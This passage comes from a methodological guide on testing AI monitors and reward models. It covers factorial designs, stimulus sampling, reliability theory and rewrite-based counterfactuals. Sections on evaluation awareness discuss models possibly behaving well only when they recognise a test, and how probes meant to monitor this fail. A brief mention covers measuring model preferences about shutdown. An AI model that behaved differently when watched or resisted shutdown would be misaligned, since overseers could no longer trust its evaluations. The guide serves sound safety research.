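which is almost twice the true value of 0.6. In these four rows, the signs for L are identical to those for E×T, so the same calculation estimates both effects, and its result is their sum, 0.6 + 0.5. Box and Hunter call such effects aliases. The estimates for errors and tone are still correct, at −1.5 and +0.9, but only because their aliases, T×L and E×L, happen to be zero. With just these four scores, the experimenter would have no way of knowing which of the three estimates was wrong.

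Running the other four versions would separate the length effect from the interaction. They give a length effect of (6.0 + 3.6)/2 − (5.0 + 4.4)/2 = 0.1, which is the main effect minus the interaction, 0.6 − 0.5. Averaging this with the 1.1 from the first four versions gives the true length effect of 0.6, and half the difference between the two estimates is the interaction of 0.5. Box and Hunter consider fractions especially useful when experiments run in sequence, because a second fraction can resolve ambiguities left by the first.

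Box and Hunter grade fractions by their resolution, written as a Roman numeral. Half fractions with three, four and five attributes have the following aliases:

| Resolution | Attributes | Versions | Alias of a main effect | Alias of a two-attribute interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III | 3 | 4 | A two-attribute interaction | A main effect |
| IV | 4 | 8 | A three-attribute interaction | Another two-attribute interaction |
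| V | 5 | 16 | A four-attribute interaction | A three-attribute interaction |

A fraction is safe to the extent that the effects aliased with the interesting ones are negligible. Box and Hunter expect interactions among three or more factors often to be small, but they advise researchers to treat this as tentative and check it as results come in. Under that assumption, a resolution IV design gives reliable main effects. An experimenter could add bullet points as a fourth attribute to the reward model test and still write only eight versions per answer, by using bullet points only in the rows with a plus sign under E×T×L. The main effects would then be fairly safe. But the experimenter couldn't separate the interaction between errors and tone from the one between length and bullet points, and a reward model may well score bullet points differently in short and long answers.

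Fractional designs are also useful for screening a long list of attributes when only a few are expected to matter. Some resolution III designs can test seven attributes in eight versions. If one attribute has a large effect and the rest have none, the results will show which one it is, and the few attributes that remain can then be tested in a full factorial. If two-attribute interactions matter from the start, a larger fraction is necessary. For eight factors, Daniel, in a paper for the Third Berkeley Symposium on statistics, recommends running a quarter of the 256 combinations. In these 64 runs, no main effect or two-factor interaction is confounded with another.

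The half fraction with three attributes is a poor choice for testing a monitor of factual errors. It is safe only if style does not change the penalty for an error, which is one of the main things to test. It also saves little, since scoring four more versions takes little work compared with writing and checking the texts. The resolution V design with five attributes is more attractive because it halves the number of versions from 32 to 16 and still separates every two-attribute interaction from every main effect.

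### A test, or only the format of a test?

A recent study of activation probes shows that crossing just two attributes can be informative. Some language models seem able to tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. It matters for safety because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Part of the evidence for this ability comes from probes that separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four options labelled A to D, while users write freely, so a probe may have learned to detect the layout.

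*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with format (benchmark or casual). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three widely used sets of knowledge, science and arithmetic questions. The casual deployment prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users. To get deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

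She fed the prompts to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear probes on its activations at each prompt's last token. The benchmark questions had been much longer than the users' messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so she selected messages with a matching distribution of lengths. This left 1,076 prompts in each of the two groups.

The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24 of the model.

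| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on crossed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten users' requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

For the standard probe, the main effect of format is about 97 percentage points and the main effect of context is about 2. After training on the crossed data, the effect of format is about 3 points and the effect of context is about 96. The pattern was nearly the same at the other layers for which Devbunova lists results, where the standard probe flagged 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten requests.

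The result for the standard probe is convincing. The original and rewritten requests had the same source, and the probe flagged only the rewritten ones. Devbunova also had requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of these new texts as evaluations. It is therefore unlikely that the probe classified the original requests so well just because it had seen them in training, or that rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 was enough to trigger it.

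An unintended change in the rewritten questions at first hid part of the format's effect. When DeepSeek-V3 produced the first set, it sometimes added an answer, for instance in a field labelled "Answer:". The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of these questions as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. For a version that combined the benchmark format with a formal tone, it rose from 51–68% to 88–91%. The answers may have lowered the figures because the benchmark questions used in training contained none.

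The evidence that the second probe learned to recognise evaluations is much weaker because of the MuTual prompts. These are opening lines from dialogues, without the rest of the conversation or the question that goes with it, so they hardly test anything. Devbunova calls them an approximation. They were also shorter than the other prompts. The probe could have reached its high accuracy by learning to recognise which collection a prompt came from, since all of the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, began as ShareGPT requests and none of the evaluation prompts did. The held-out prompts came from the same collections, so the probe's accuracy on them can't rule this out.

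Devbunova also applied both probes to AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, and each probe classified every prompt as deployment. A probe that recognised evaluations in general should have flagged at least some of them. She concludes that such probes shouldn't serve as general-purpose safety monitors. A better version of the weak group might include casual messages that people wrote specifically to test a model and similar messages from ordinary users.

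### Combinations that do not occur naturally

Some combinations of attributes are impossible. A request for a birthday poem, for example, has no natural multiple-choice form. Devbunova had a model pick out the user requests that could sensibly become benchmark questions, and had only those rewritten, so her figure of 94.5% applies only to requests that resemble knowledge, science or arithmetic questions. This selection does not explain the effect of format, because the standard probe classified none of the original requests as evaluations, whatever their subject.

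The rewriting also makes it unclear what the fourth group represents. A user's question about photosynthesis looks like an exam question to any reader once it has four options and no trace of the user. The label "deployment prompt" describes its origin, which a probe may be unable to detect from the text alone. The group still helps show that the standard probe responds to layout, but it is less useful for estimating the probe's false alarm rate in practice, because few users may send such prompts.

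Some combinations of attributes are contradictory. An answer of "I don't know" makes no claim, so it can't also contain a wrong date. Crossing refusals with factual errors therefore leaves one of the four cells empty. The interaction can't be estimated, and it makes no sense to average the effect of an error over refusals and answers. The experimenter can define one attribute with three levels (correct answer, wrong answer and refusal) and cross it with tone or length where the combinations are possible.

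More often, a combination is possible but rare. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected used assertive words, whereas half of the wrong answers in the 2×2×2 design are confident. The main effect of −1.5 gives equal weight to the penalties for plain errors (2.0) and confident errors (1.0). If only 2.1% of errors were confident, the average penalty would be 1.98. The −1.5 figure assumes that every combination is equally common, which is not true of any chatbot's answers. It can be used to compare two reward models on the same texts, but predicting how a monitor will perform in use requires weighting each cell by its natural frequency.

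The experiment should still include the rare cells. Training on the reward model in the example would favour confident errors over plain ones, so a combination that is rare today could become common. Publishing the eight mean scores along with the main effects lets others calculate the average for their own mix of answers.

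## Sampling many wordings of the same attribute

An experimenter who adds "definitely" to 500 answers has a large sample of answers but only one wording of a confident tone. Even 5,000 answers would not show whether the monitor responds to confidence or to that particular word. Suppose the experimenter instead tries six phrases on the same 500 answers and gets these invented results for the error monitor:

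| Phrase added | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| definitely | +0.35 |
| certainly | +0.29 |
| undoubtedly | +0.22 |
| beyond question | +0.06 |
| and there is no doubt about it | 0.00 |
| I am sure that | −0.02 |

If the changes for "definitely" have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√500 = 0.013, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.38. This estimate is precise, but it covers only one word. The sample for confident tone in general is the six phrases, whose effects have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.157. The standard error of that mean is 0.157/√6 = 0.064, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32, so the average effect of a confident tone could be zero.

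Psychologists have made the same mistake when using people as stimuli. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses. Some found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and others found no difference. The researchers had typically filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups. Wells and Windschitl argue that an experiment comparing one particular child with one particular adult has an effective sample size of one, however many participants it has.

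In a paired test of a monitor, each answer appears in both versions, so an unusual answer mainly limits how far the result generalizes. But the phrase added to vary the attribute appears in only one version, so any peculiarity it has becomes part of the measured effect.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to the error of analysing the words in an experiment as if no others mattered (a fixed effect), then drawing conclusions about language in general. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, point out that language materials are nearly always a sample, because nobody could list every possible sentence. Ignoring this produces false positives. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that tests which treated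 only the participants or only the words as a sample could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's remedy combined a test across participants with one across words. Researchers can now fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates both kinds of variation together.

### Two million sentences from one template

Tests of social bias in language models have often relied on very few wordings. One test of gender bias used a single template to produce about two million sentence pairs, such as "A doctor bought a car" and "A woman bought a car". A model had to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited this template and others by hand, for instance by changing the tense or using synonyms, while keeping the essential content. They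 then measured the bias of the language model RoBERTa again.

In the sentence-pair test, one measure of the difference between men and women shrank by 81% on average, from −0.037 to 0.007. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the share of negative traits that the model associated more with men than with women rose from 21% to an average of 55% across four edited templates. Changing "is" to "was" in the original template raised the share to 71%, while using "can be described as" reduced it to 3%. In a sentiment classification test, 13 of 40 edited templates changed the conclusion about whether the model favoured men, women or neither.

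An 81% fall from 0.037 is a small change in absolute terms. Some of the edits also weren't exact paraphrases. Seshadri and colleagues required only a similar meaning, which a small group of language researchers checked, and a model might reasonably treat "was" differently from "is". But "can be described as" hardly changes the meaning, and someone who started with that template would have found almost all the negative traits associated more with women, instead of about four in five.

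### Splitting the variance

Researchers can use generalizability theory to measure how much such choices matter. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and it is common in educational testing. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus one error term, X = T + E. Generalizability theory splits the error by source, X = T + E₁ + E₂ + ⋯ (NCME, *Introduction to Generalizability Theory*, 2025). The objects of measurement are the things a researcher wants to tell apart, and facets are the conditions that could have been different, such as the wording or the choice of test items.

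Suppose a developer wants to know which of several reward models penalizes hedging most. The objects of measurement are the reward models, and the facets are the hedging phrases and the answers that receive them. If the developer adds each of k phrases to each of n answers, the reliability of the comparison is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘₐ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between the models' true average penalties. The interaction σ²ₘw measures how much the models' ranking changes from phrase to phrase, σ²ₘₐ does the same for answers, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means another sample of phrases and answers would give the same ranking, and 0 means the ranking is entirely due to the choice of sample.

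This example uses invented variances of 4, 8, 2 and 20 to compare two designs that each require 1,000 edited answers per model. With one phrase and 1,000 answers, reliability is 4/(4 + 8 + 0.002 + 0.02) = 0.33. Adding answers cannot raise it above 4/(4 + 8), which also rounds to 0.33. With ten phrases and 100 answers, reliability is 4/(4 + 0.8 + 0.02 + 0.02) = 0.83.

The formula leaves out the main effect of wording because a phrase that lowers every model's score by the same number of points doesn't change their ranking. If the developer wants to report the size of the penalty, the error also includes the main effects of phrases and answers and the interaction between them, so reliability is lower.

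The instructions to a judge model are another wording to sample. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. Repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agreed closely, at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once other models and wordings counted as possible sources of error. Repeating that rating five times raised its reliability to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each gave 0.88. Averaging over wordings does not remove a bias that they all share. Kishore also built a preference for longer texts into the simulated judges, and the reliability figures did not reveal it.

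### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to probes for evaluation awareness, the ability that Devbunova studied by crossing context with format. Researchers often build such a probe by taking a model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting its average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space. They then measure how well this direction separates a different set of prompts, labelled as testing or deployment. The score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so it lies between 0 and 0.5.

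Some researchers use this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the score rises with model size, while Manek (2026) found that it falls. Each study used one way of announcing an evaluation. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, including a leaderboard and a certification, and six deployment framings, including customer support and a coding tool. He put all 36 combinations around identical task text. He then built a direction from each combination for four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored it on the same 400 prompts.

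Three of the combinations share an evaluation framing in which human supervisors watch the session. Only the deployment framing differs:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

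A researcher could therefore conclude that awareness increases with size, decreases with size or has no relation to it, depending on a paragraph that isn't reported with a published score. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts into halves and calculated each combination's trend in each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller samples. The trends therefore depend mostly on the framings rather than on which prompts were used, although they still describe only four models.

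Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one combination of framings and one sample of prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and prompts. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80, because the four models differed very little once Noël averaged over framings.

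He repeated the experiment on two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The correlations again ranged from clearly negative to almost +1, but 67% and 83% of them, respectively, were positive, and the model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% and 13.1%. The sensitivity to framing therefore carries over from Qwen2.5 to the other models, though the exact figures differ.

Noël may have produced this variance himself by writing unusually diverse framings. He replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall within his range, so his framings cover what researchers do in practice and don't go beyond it. This reply is weak because his range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and a correlation can only lie between −1 and +1, so almost any published result would have fallen inside it. The framings also differ in more than phrasing. One describes a private chat that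 nobody records, and another describes an agent in the middle of a job, so the resulting directions may partly reflect privacy or the type of work. Noël concedes that the size of the framing effect is specific to his design. Framings written independently by several research groups would give a better estimate. Still, all of his framings fit the usual description of the method, which includes no rule for choosing between them.

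### A direction without content

Noël also tested how high a direction could score if it contained no information about evaluation. Manek had released the material for a direction built from 204 questions, each in two versions with activations aᵢ and bᵢ. The original direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. For the control, Noël multiplied each difference by a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1.

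The control keeps the questions and the method but removes any consistent difference between the two versions. Noël tested four models with two prompt layouts each, and the control's average score ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

A meaningless direction can do this well partly because the score uses the best of many layers. The test prompts are also easy to separate for reasons unrelated to awareness. One group is synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other is real user requests, and a classifier that only counts words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël's control shows that a score of 0.190 has to be compared with about 0.2 rather than with zero, but he doesn't conclude that the published directions are meaningless.

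### How many wordings, and which ones

Some recent tests use many wordings from the start. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has a judge model answer 20 differently worded questions about whether a conversation is a test, and averages the answers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to measure models' preferences about matters such as shutdown and memory loss. Even after averaging over all five, the reliability of the models' rankings was 0.348, and Hung estimates that it would take about 38 formats to reach 0.80. These formats differ more than paraphrases do, since in one the model chooses between two outcomes and in another it gives an exchange rate.

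Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three types of prompt across several language models and found that the prompt accounted for little of the variance. Estimates of reliability can be very imprecise when they are based on few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a reliability of 0.251 for a combined safety score from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

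Researchers don't agree on how many wordings to use. Kishore recommends six to ten. Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about nine wordings for Qwen2.5, if the models differ as much as the published scores imply, and ten for OLMo-2, based on the differences he measured. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, suggest 40 participants and 40 stimuli per condition. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the tradition that followed Clark. He thinks five to ten stimuli are often more than enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations, and that consistency across stimuli matters more than the average.

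A small pilot can help decide how many phrases to use when testing a monitor. With the standard deviation of 0.157 from the six phrases, estimating the average effect of confident tone to within 0.10 would take about twelve phrases. But six phrases give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times as large, so planning for more than twelve is safer.

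The choice of phrases matters as much as their number. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the variation between wordings, while paraphrases that change the meaning exaggerate it. He advises researchers to decide first what must stay constant, then have two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. Wordings made by combining a few parts are not independent of each other. When Noël treated his 36 combinations as 36 separate wordings, the reliability of the full design was 0.629, compared with 0.257 when the analysis accounted for their being built from six framings of each kind.

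Both Noël and Simonsohn want researchers to report the result for every wording. Simonsohn's stimulus plot shows the effects in order of size, next to the spread that chance would produce if all the true effects were equal. He reanalysed a study in which participants chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, participants chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But about half of the photographs showed a significant effect, and participants chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one.

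Although the six phrases raised the error monitor's score by an average of 0.15, the three single adverbs raised it by 0.22 to 0.35 and the three longer phrases had almost no effect. The monitor may be responding to adverbs rather than to confidence. The experimenter can test this with adverbs that don't express confidence, such as "historically" or "officially".

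## Writing the variants and correcting for unintended changes

Inserting "historically" into a sentence adds only one word. Most attributes need larger edits, which are more likely to include an off-target change, meaning any difference between the two versions other than the attribute under test. Rewriting an answer to sound more cautious may also remove typos, add length or drop a fact. If the monitor responds to one of these changes, the test will show a false effect of caution.

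To create variants, experimenters can fill in a template, apply a fixed rule, ask a person to edit the text or ask a language model to rewrite it. The methods that produce the most natural text tend to give the least control over what changes.

### Templates and fixed rules

A template is a sentence with a blank, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". The other words stay the same, but some ways of filling the blank produce odder sentences than others. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put the names of six racial groups into such sentences and had language models classify the sentiment. The models tended to misclassify positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they mentioned white people than when they mentioned other groups.

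Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects a real bias against white people. Writers tend to mention race only when someone isn't white, so "a white cartoonist" is unusual text, and models may make more errors on unusual text. They haven't confirmed this explanation. If it is right, changing the race in the template also changed how unusual the sentence was.

A rule makes the same mechanical change to existing text, such as inserting "definitely" before the verb or swapping "he" for "she". The experimenter knows exactly which characters changed, and anyone can repeat the edit. But a rule applies regardless of meaning. Swapping the gender words in a medical case can produce a male patient with ovarian cancer, so in *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used cases without sex-specific conditions. They also point out that even a one-word swap is a compound treatment,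 because the model receives both the new attribute and a particular word with its own frequency and associations.

### People as editors

A human editor can change what a passage conveys and repair the sentences around it. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews, this way. They paid 183 people 25 cents per edit to change what a review conveyed about one aspect of the visit (food, service, noise or ambiance) and leave everything else unchanged. This expanded 2,299 real reviews into 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the edit's goal.

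That success rate covers only the target attribute. One editor had to add a comment about noise to a review that complained "this is a HOTEL restaurant". The edited version calls it "an extremely loud restaurant" and no longer mentions the hotel. The aspect labels cover only food, service, noise and ambiance, so they don't capture this loss. In another pair that should differ only in service, one version describes the ambiance as "quiet" and the other misspells the word as "quite".

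Many edits were also large. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, the distances between originals and edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. For 176 edits, the researchers had two versions written from the same review with the same goal. When people rated the whole review, most of these pairs were within one star of each other, so the choice of editor added some noise but seldom changed the overall rating much.

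Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate the true counterfactual, because they don't come from the process that produced the original text. They propose controlling that process. The experimenter specifies a set of concepts, such as a job applicant's race and education, and how they depend on each other. A language model then writes a CV from the values of these concepts, a template and a description of the author. To make the counterfactual, the experimenter changes one value, updates any values that depend on it, and has the model write the CV again with the same template and author description and no randomness.

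The result is exact by definition, since it is defined as whatever this process produces when one value changes. But the model writes the whole text again from scratch, so any accidental difference in wording counts as part of the effect. Even the original texts are synthetic, whereas Abraham and colleagues started with reviews by real customers.

### Language models as editors

Most recent tests have a language model rewrite existing outputs, which costs far less than hiring people. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60. Human editors would have cost $12,500 at 25 cents per edit. A model can also change attributes such as helpfulness, for which nobody could write a mechanical rule.

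The drawback is that models change things they weren't asked to change. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how written arguments changed when models improved them. In most collections the texts became about 5% to 37% shorter on average, but in one they became 40% longer. The models also used longer words and shorter sentences.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied such side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary range or length by specified amounts, and measured all four with fixed formulas. They scored each rewrite by how much of its total change went in directions nobody had requested, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The best model in their main comparison, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718. Adding an instruction not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating several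 rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better. With four attempts, even the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached a median of 0.673.

These models are now old, but newer ones still make unrequested changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, told Gemma 4 31B to reword passages while keeping every factual claim and qualification. A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 had a possible change of meaning besides the one Kaliutau had planted. Devbunova's rewritten prompts had the same kind of fault, since they sometimes came back with an answer attached.

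Researchers usually accept this and try to limit its effects. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on pairs in which a language model has improved or degraded one attribute. The paper calls the pairs approximations and notes that other attributes may change too. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of judge models, accepts a rewritten text only if it meets limits on length and word overlap with the original.

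### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues take a different approach, which they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). When a model rewrites an answer to change one attribute, it also makes unintended changes, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of rewriting. RATE has the model rewrite that version again to restore the attribute's original value, then compares the two rewrites, so that both sides of the comparison contain unintended changes.

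Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. R is the monitor's score. The procedure is as follows:

1. Label each original answer according to whether it has the attribute (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0).
2. Have the model rewrite the answer to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value, with the same kind of instruction.
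4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

For an answer that originally had the attribute, the difference is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for one that lacked it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The mean of δ over the answers that had the attribute estimates the ATT, and the mean over those that lacked it estimates the ATU. The average of the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group, estimates the ATE.

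To show why the second rewrite matters, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then misspelled words in the reviews that did. One of these reviews went through the procedure like this:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
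| Rewrite | Great to see some | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see some | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. But GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the reward model penalizes typos. RATE compares the two rewrites, both free of typos, and finds an effect of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

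The same thing happens with less predictable changes. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, and then "My ex-girlfriend". The break-up is an off-target change, but it appears in both rewrites. Their scores are −5.2 and −5.1, so the estimated effect is only −0.1.

### Two assumptions and how they fail

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, these averages are correct in expectation and become more precise as the sample grows. In their proof, Z is everything the rewriting model never changes, such as the subject, and V is everything it may change, such as typos. V′ is V after one rewrite, and V″ is V after two.

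The first assumption is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Formally, V′ and V″ are random draws from the same distribution, whether the model was adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that these changes add to the score without interacting with anything else, so that the score is a sum f(W, Z) + g(V). (The prompt is left out here for simplicity.) For an answer that had the attribute, the difference between the rewrites is then

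δ = f(1, Z) + g(V″) − f(0, Z) − g(V′).

Since V′ and V″ have the same distribution, g(V″) and g(V′) are equal on average and cancel. This leaves f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. A single rewrite would also leave g(V) − g(V′), the effect of correcting the typos.

RATE can give a wrong estimate when the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose a reward model ignores hedging but scores formal answers 0.2 points higher than casual ones, and the rewriting model makes an answer formal whenever it adds hedges and casual whenever it removes them. Every hedged rewrite is then formal and every unhedged one casual, so RATE reports an effect of +0.2 when the true effect is zero. The results would not reveal the error, because a casual answer without hedges would be casual again after two rewrites, with its original score, and the ATT and ATU would agree.

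This kind of failure is plausible. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, the model also made them more formal. If requests for easier text don't raise formality equally, a RATE estimate for reading difficulty will include part of the effect of formality. A model is likely to change attributes together when they tend to occur together in ordinary writing.

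Off-target changes can also accumulate. If every rewrite adds ten words, a text rewritten twice will be ten words longer than the same text rewritten once. If the reward model gives 0.02 points per word, this adds 0.2 to the estimated ATT and subtracts 0.2 from the estimated ATU. The errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but a developer who needs the ATT will get a wrong answer. Comparing the average lengths of the first and second rewrites would show the problem.

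The assumption of no interaction fails if a monitor treats the attribute differently in polished and unpolished text. Consider a reward model with these invented scores:

| | Plain | Hedged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With typos | 2 | 2 |
| Without typos | 5 | 4 |

If all the original answers have typos, hedging has no effect on their scores. The rewriting model removes the typos, so RATE compares a score of 4 for hedged text with 5 for unhedged text and estimates an effect of −1. That estimate is correct for clean text but not for the original answers.

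Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, so violating one doesn't always produce an error. If the monitor in the first example ignored formality, the rewriting model's unintended changes to formality would cause no error.

### What the experiments show

In the full version of the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words step by step and scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model. As that share rose, the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

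In their other experiment with a known answer, length should hardly affect a sentiment classifier, even in samples where most positive reviews are long. The single rewrite did fairly well, with an estimate near zero that drifted downwards as length and sentiment became more correlated. RATE gave almost the same result for every sample. A single rewrite may therefore be good enough when the monitor doesn't respond much to the rewriting model's habits, but an experimenter can't know beforehand whether it does.

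In both experiments the true effect is about zero, so a method that always returned zero would have passed. Reber and colleagues partly address this by testing how helpfulness affects scores from ArmoRM, another reward model. They expected a positive effect that would stay the same when they changed how often helpful answers were also complex. The naive difference grew as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while RATE's estimate was positive and nearly constant. RATE can therefore detect an effect, but the test can't show whether its estimate is accurate, because nobody knows the effect's true size. The typo experiment also suits RATE, because GPT-4o corrects spelling in almost every rewrite, whatever the direction.

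RATE gave much smaller effects of length on real reward models than the naive difference did, so Reber and colleagues suggest that these models' well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluations. They also found signs that the model designed to be less biased towards length had come to penalize complexity.

The finding on length needs some caution because GPT-4o was told only to make each answer "longer" or "shorter", not by how much. If it changed the length by less than the typical gap between long and short originals, the effect would be smaller for that reason alone. Dividing the effect by the number of words added would make the two comparisons fairer.

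### An answer about rewritten text

Because RATE's final comparison leaves out the originals, it measures how a monitor responds to text that a particular model has rewritten. If the assumption of no interaction holds, the effect is the same for the originals. Otherwise, the result may not apply to them, as in the example with typos. This matters more for answers that people typed in a hurry than for a chatbot's answers, which are already polished.

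Rewriting can also change the strength of the attribute. One of the paper's randomly chosen samples is an answer that introduces bouillabaisse as a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the dataset labels it negative. GPT-4o rewrote it to call the soup "wonderful", then rewrote that version to call it "disappointing". ArmoRM scored the original 0.100, the positive rewrite 0.102 and the negative rewrite 0.051. The estimated effect is 0.002 with a single rewrite but 0.052 with RATE, which compares the two rewrites, because the negative rewrite is far more negative than the original.

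In another sample, the original answer asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. The first rewrite, which was supposed to be more positive, instead explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding people to help with tasks, and the second rewrite kept the explanation. The two rewrites are still a reasonable pair for measuring sentiment, but they provide no information about requests for clarification like the original answer.

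*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also used the rewriting procedure, producing answers with more of a given feature, such as jargon, and comparing them with the base answers. Such a comparison cancels the effect of rewriting only if the base answers were also rewritten, which is worth checking in any study that uses the procedure.

### Has the target changed, and has anything else?

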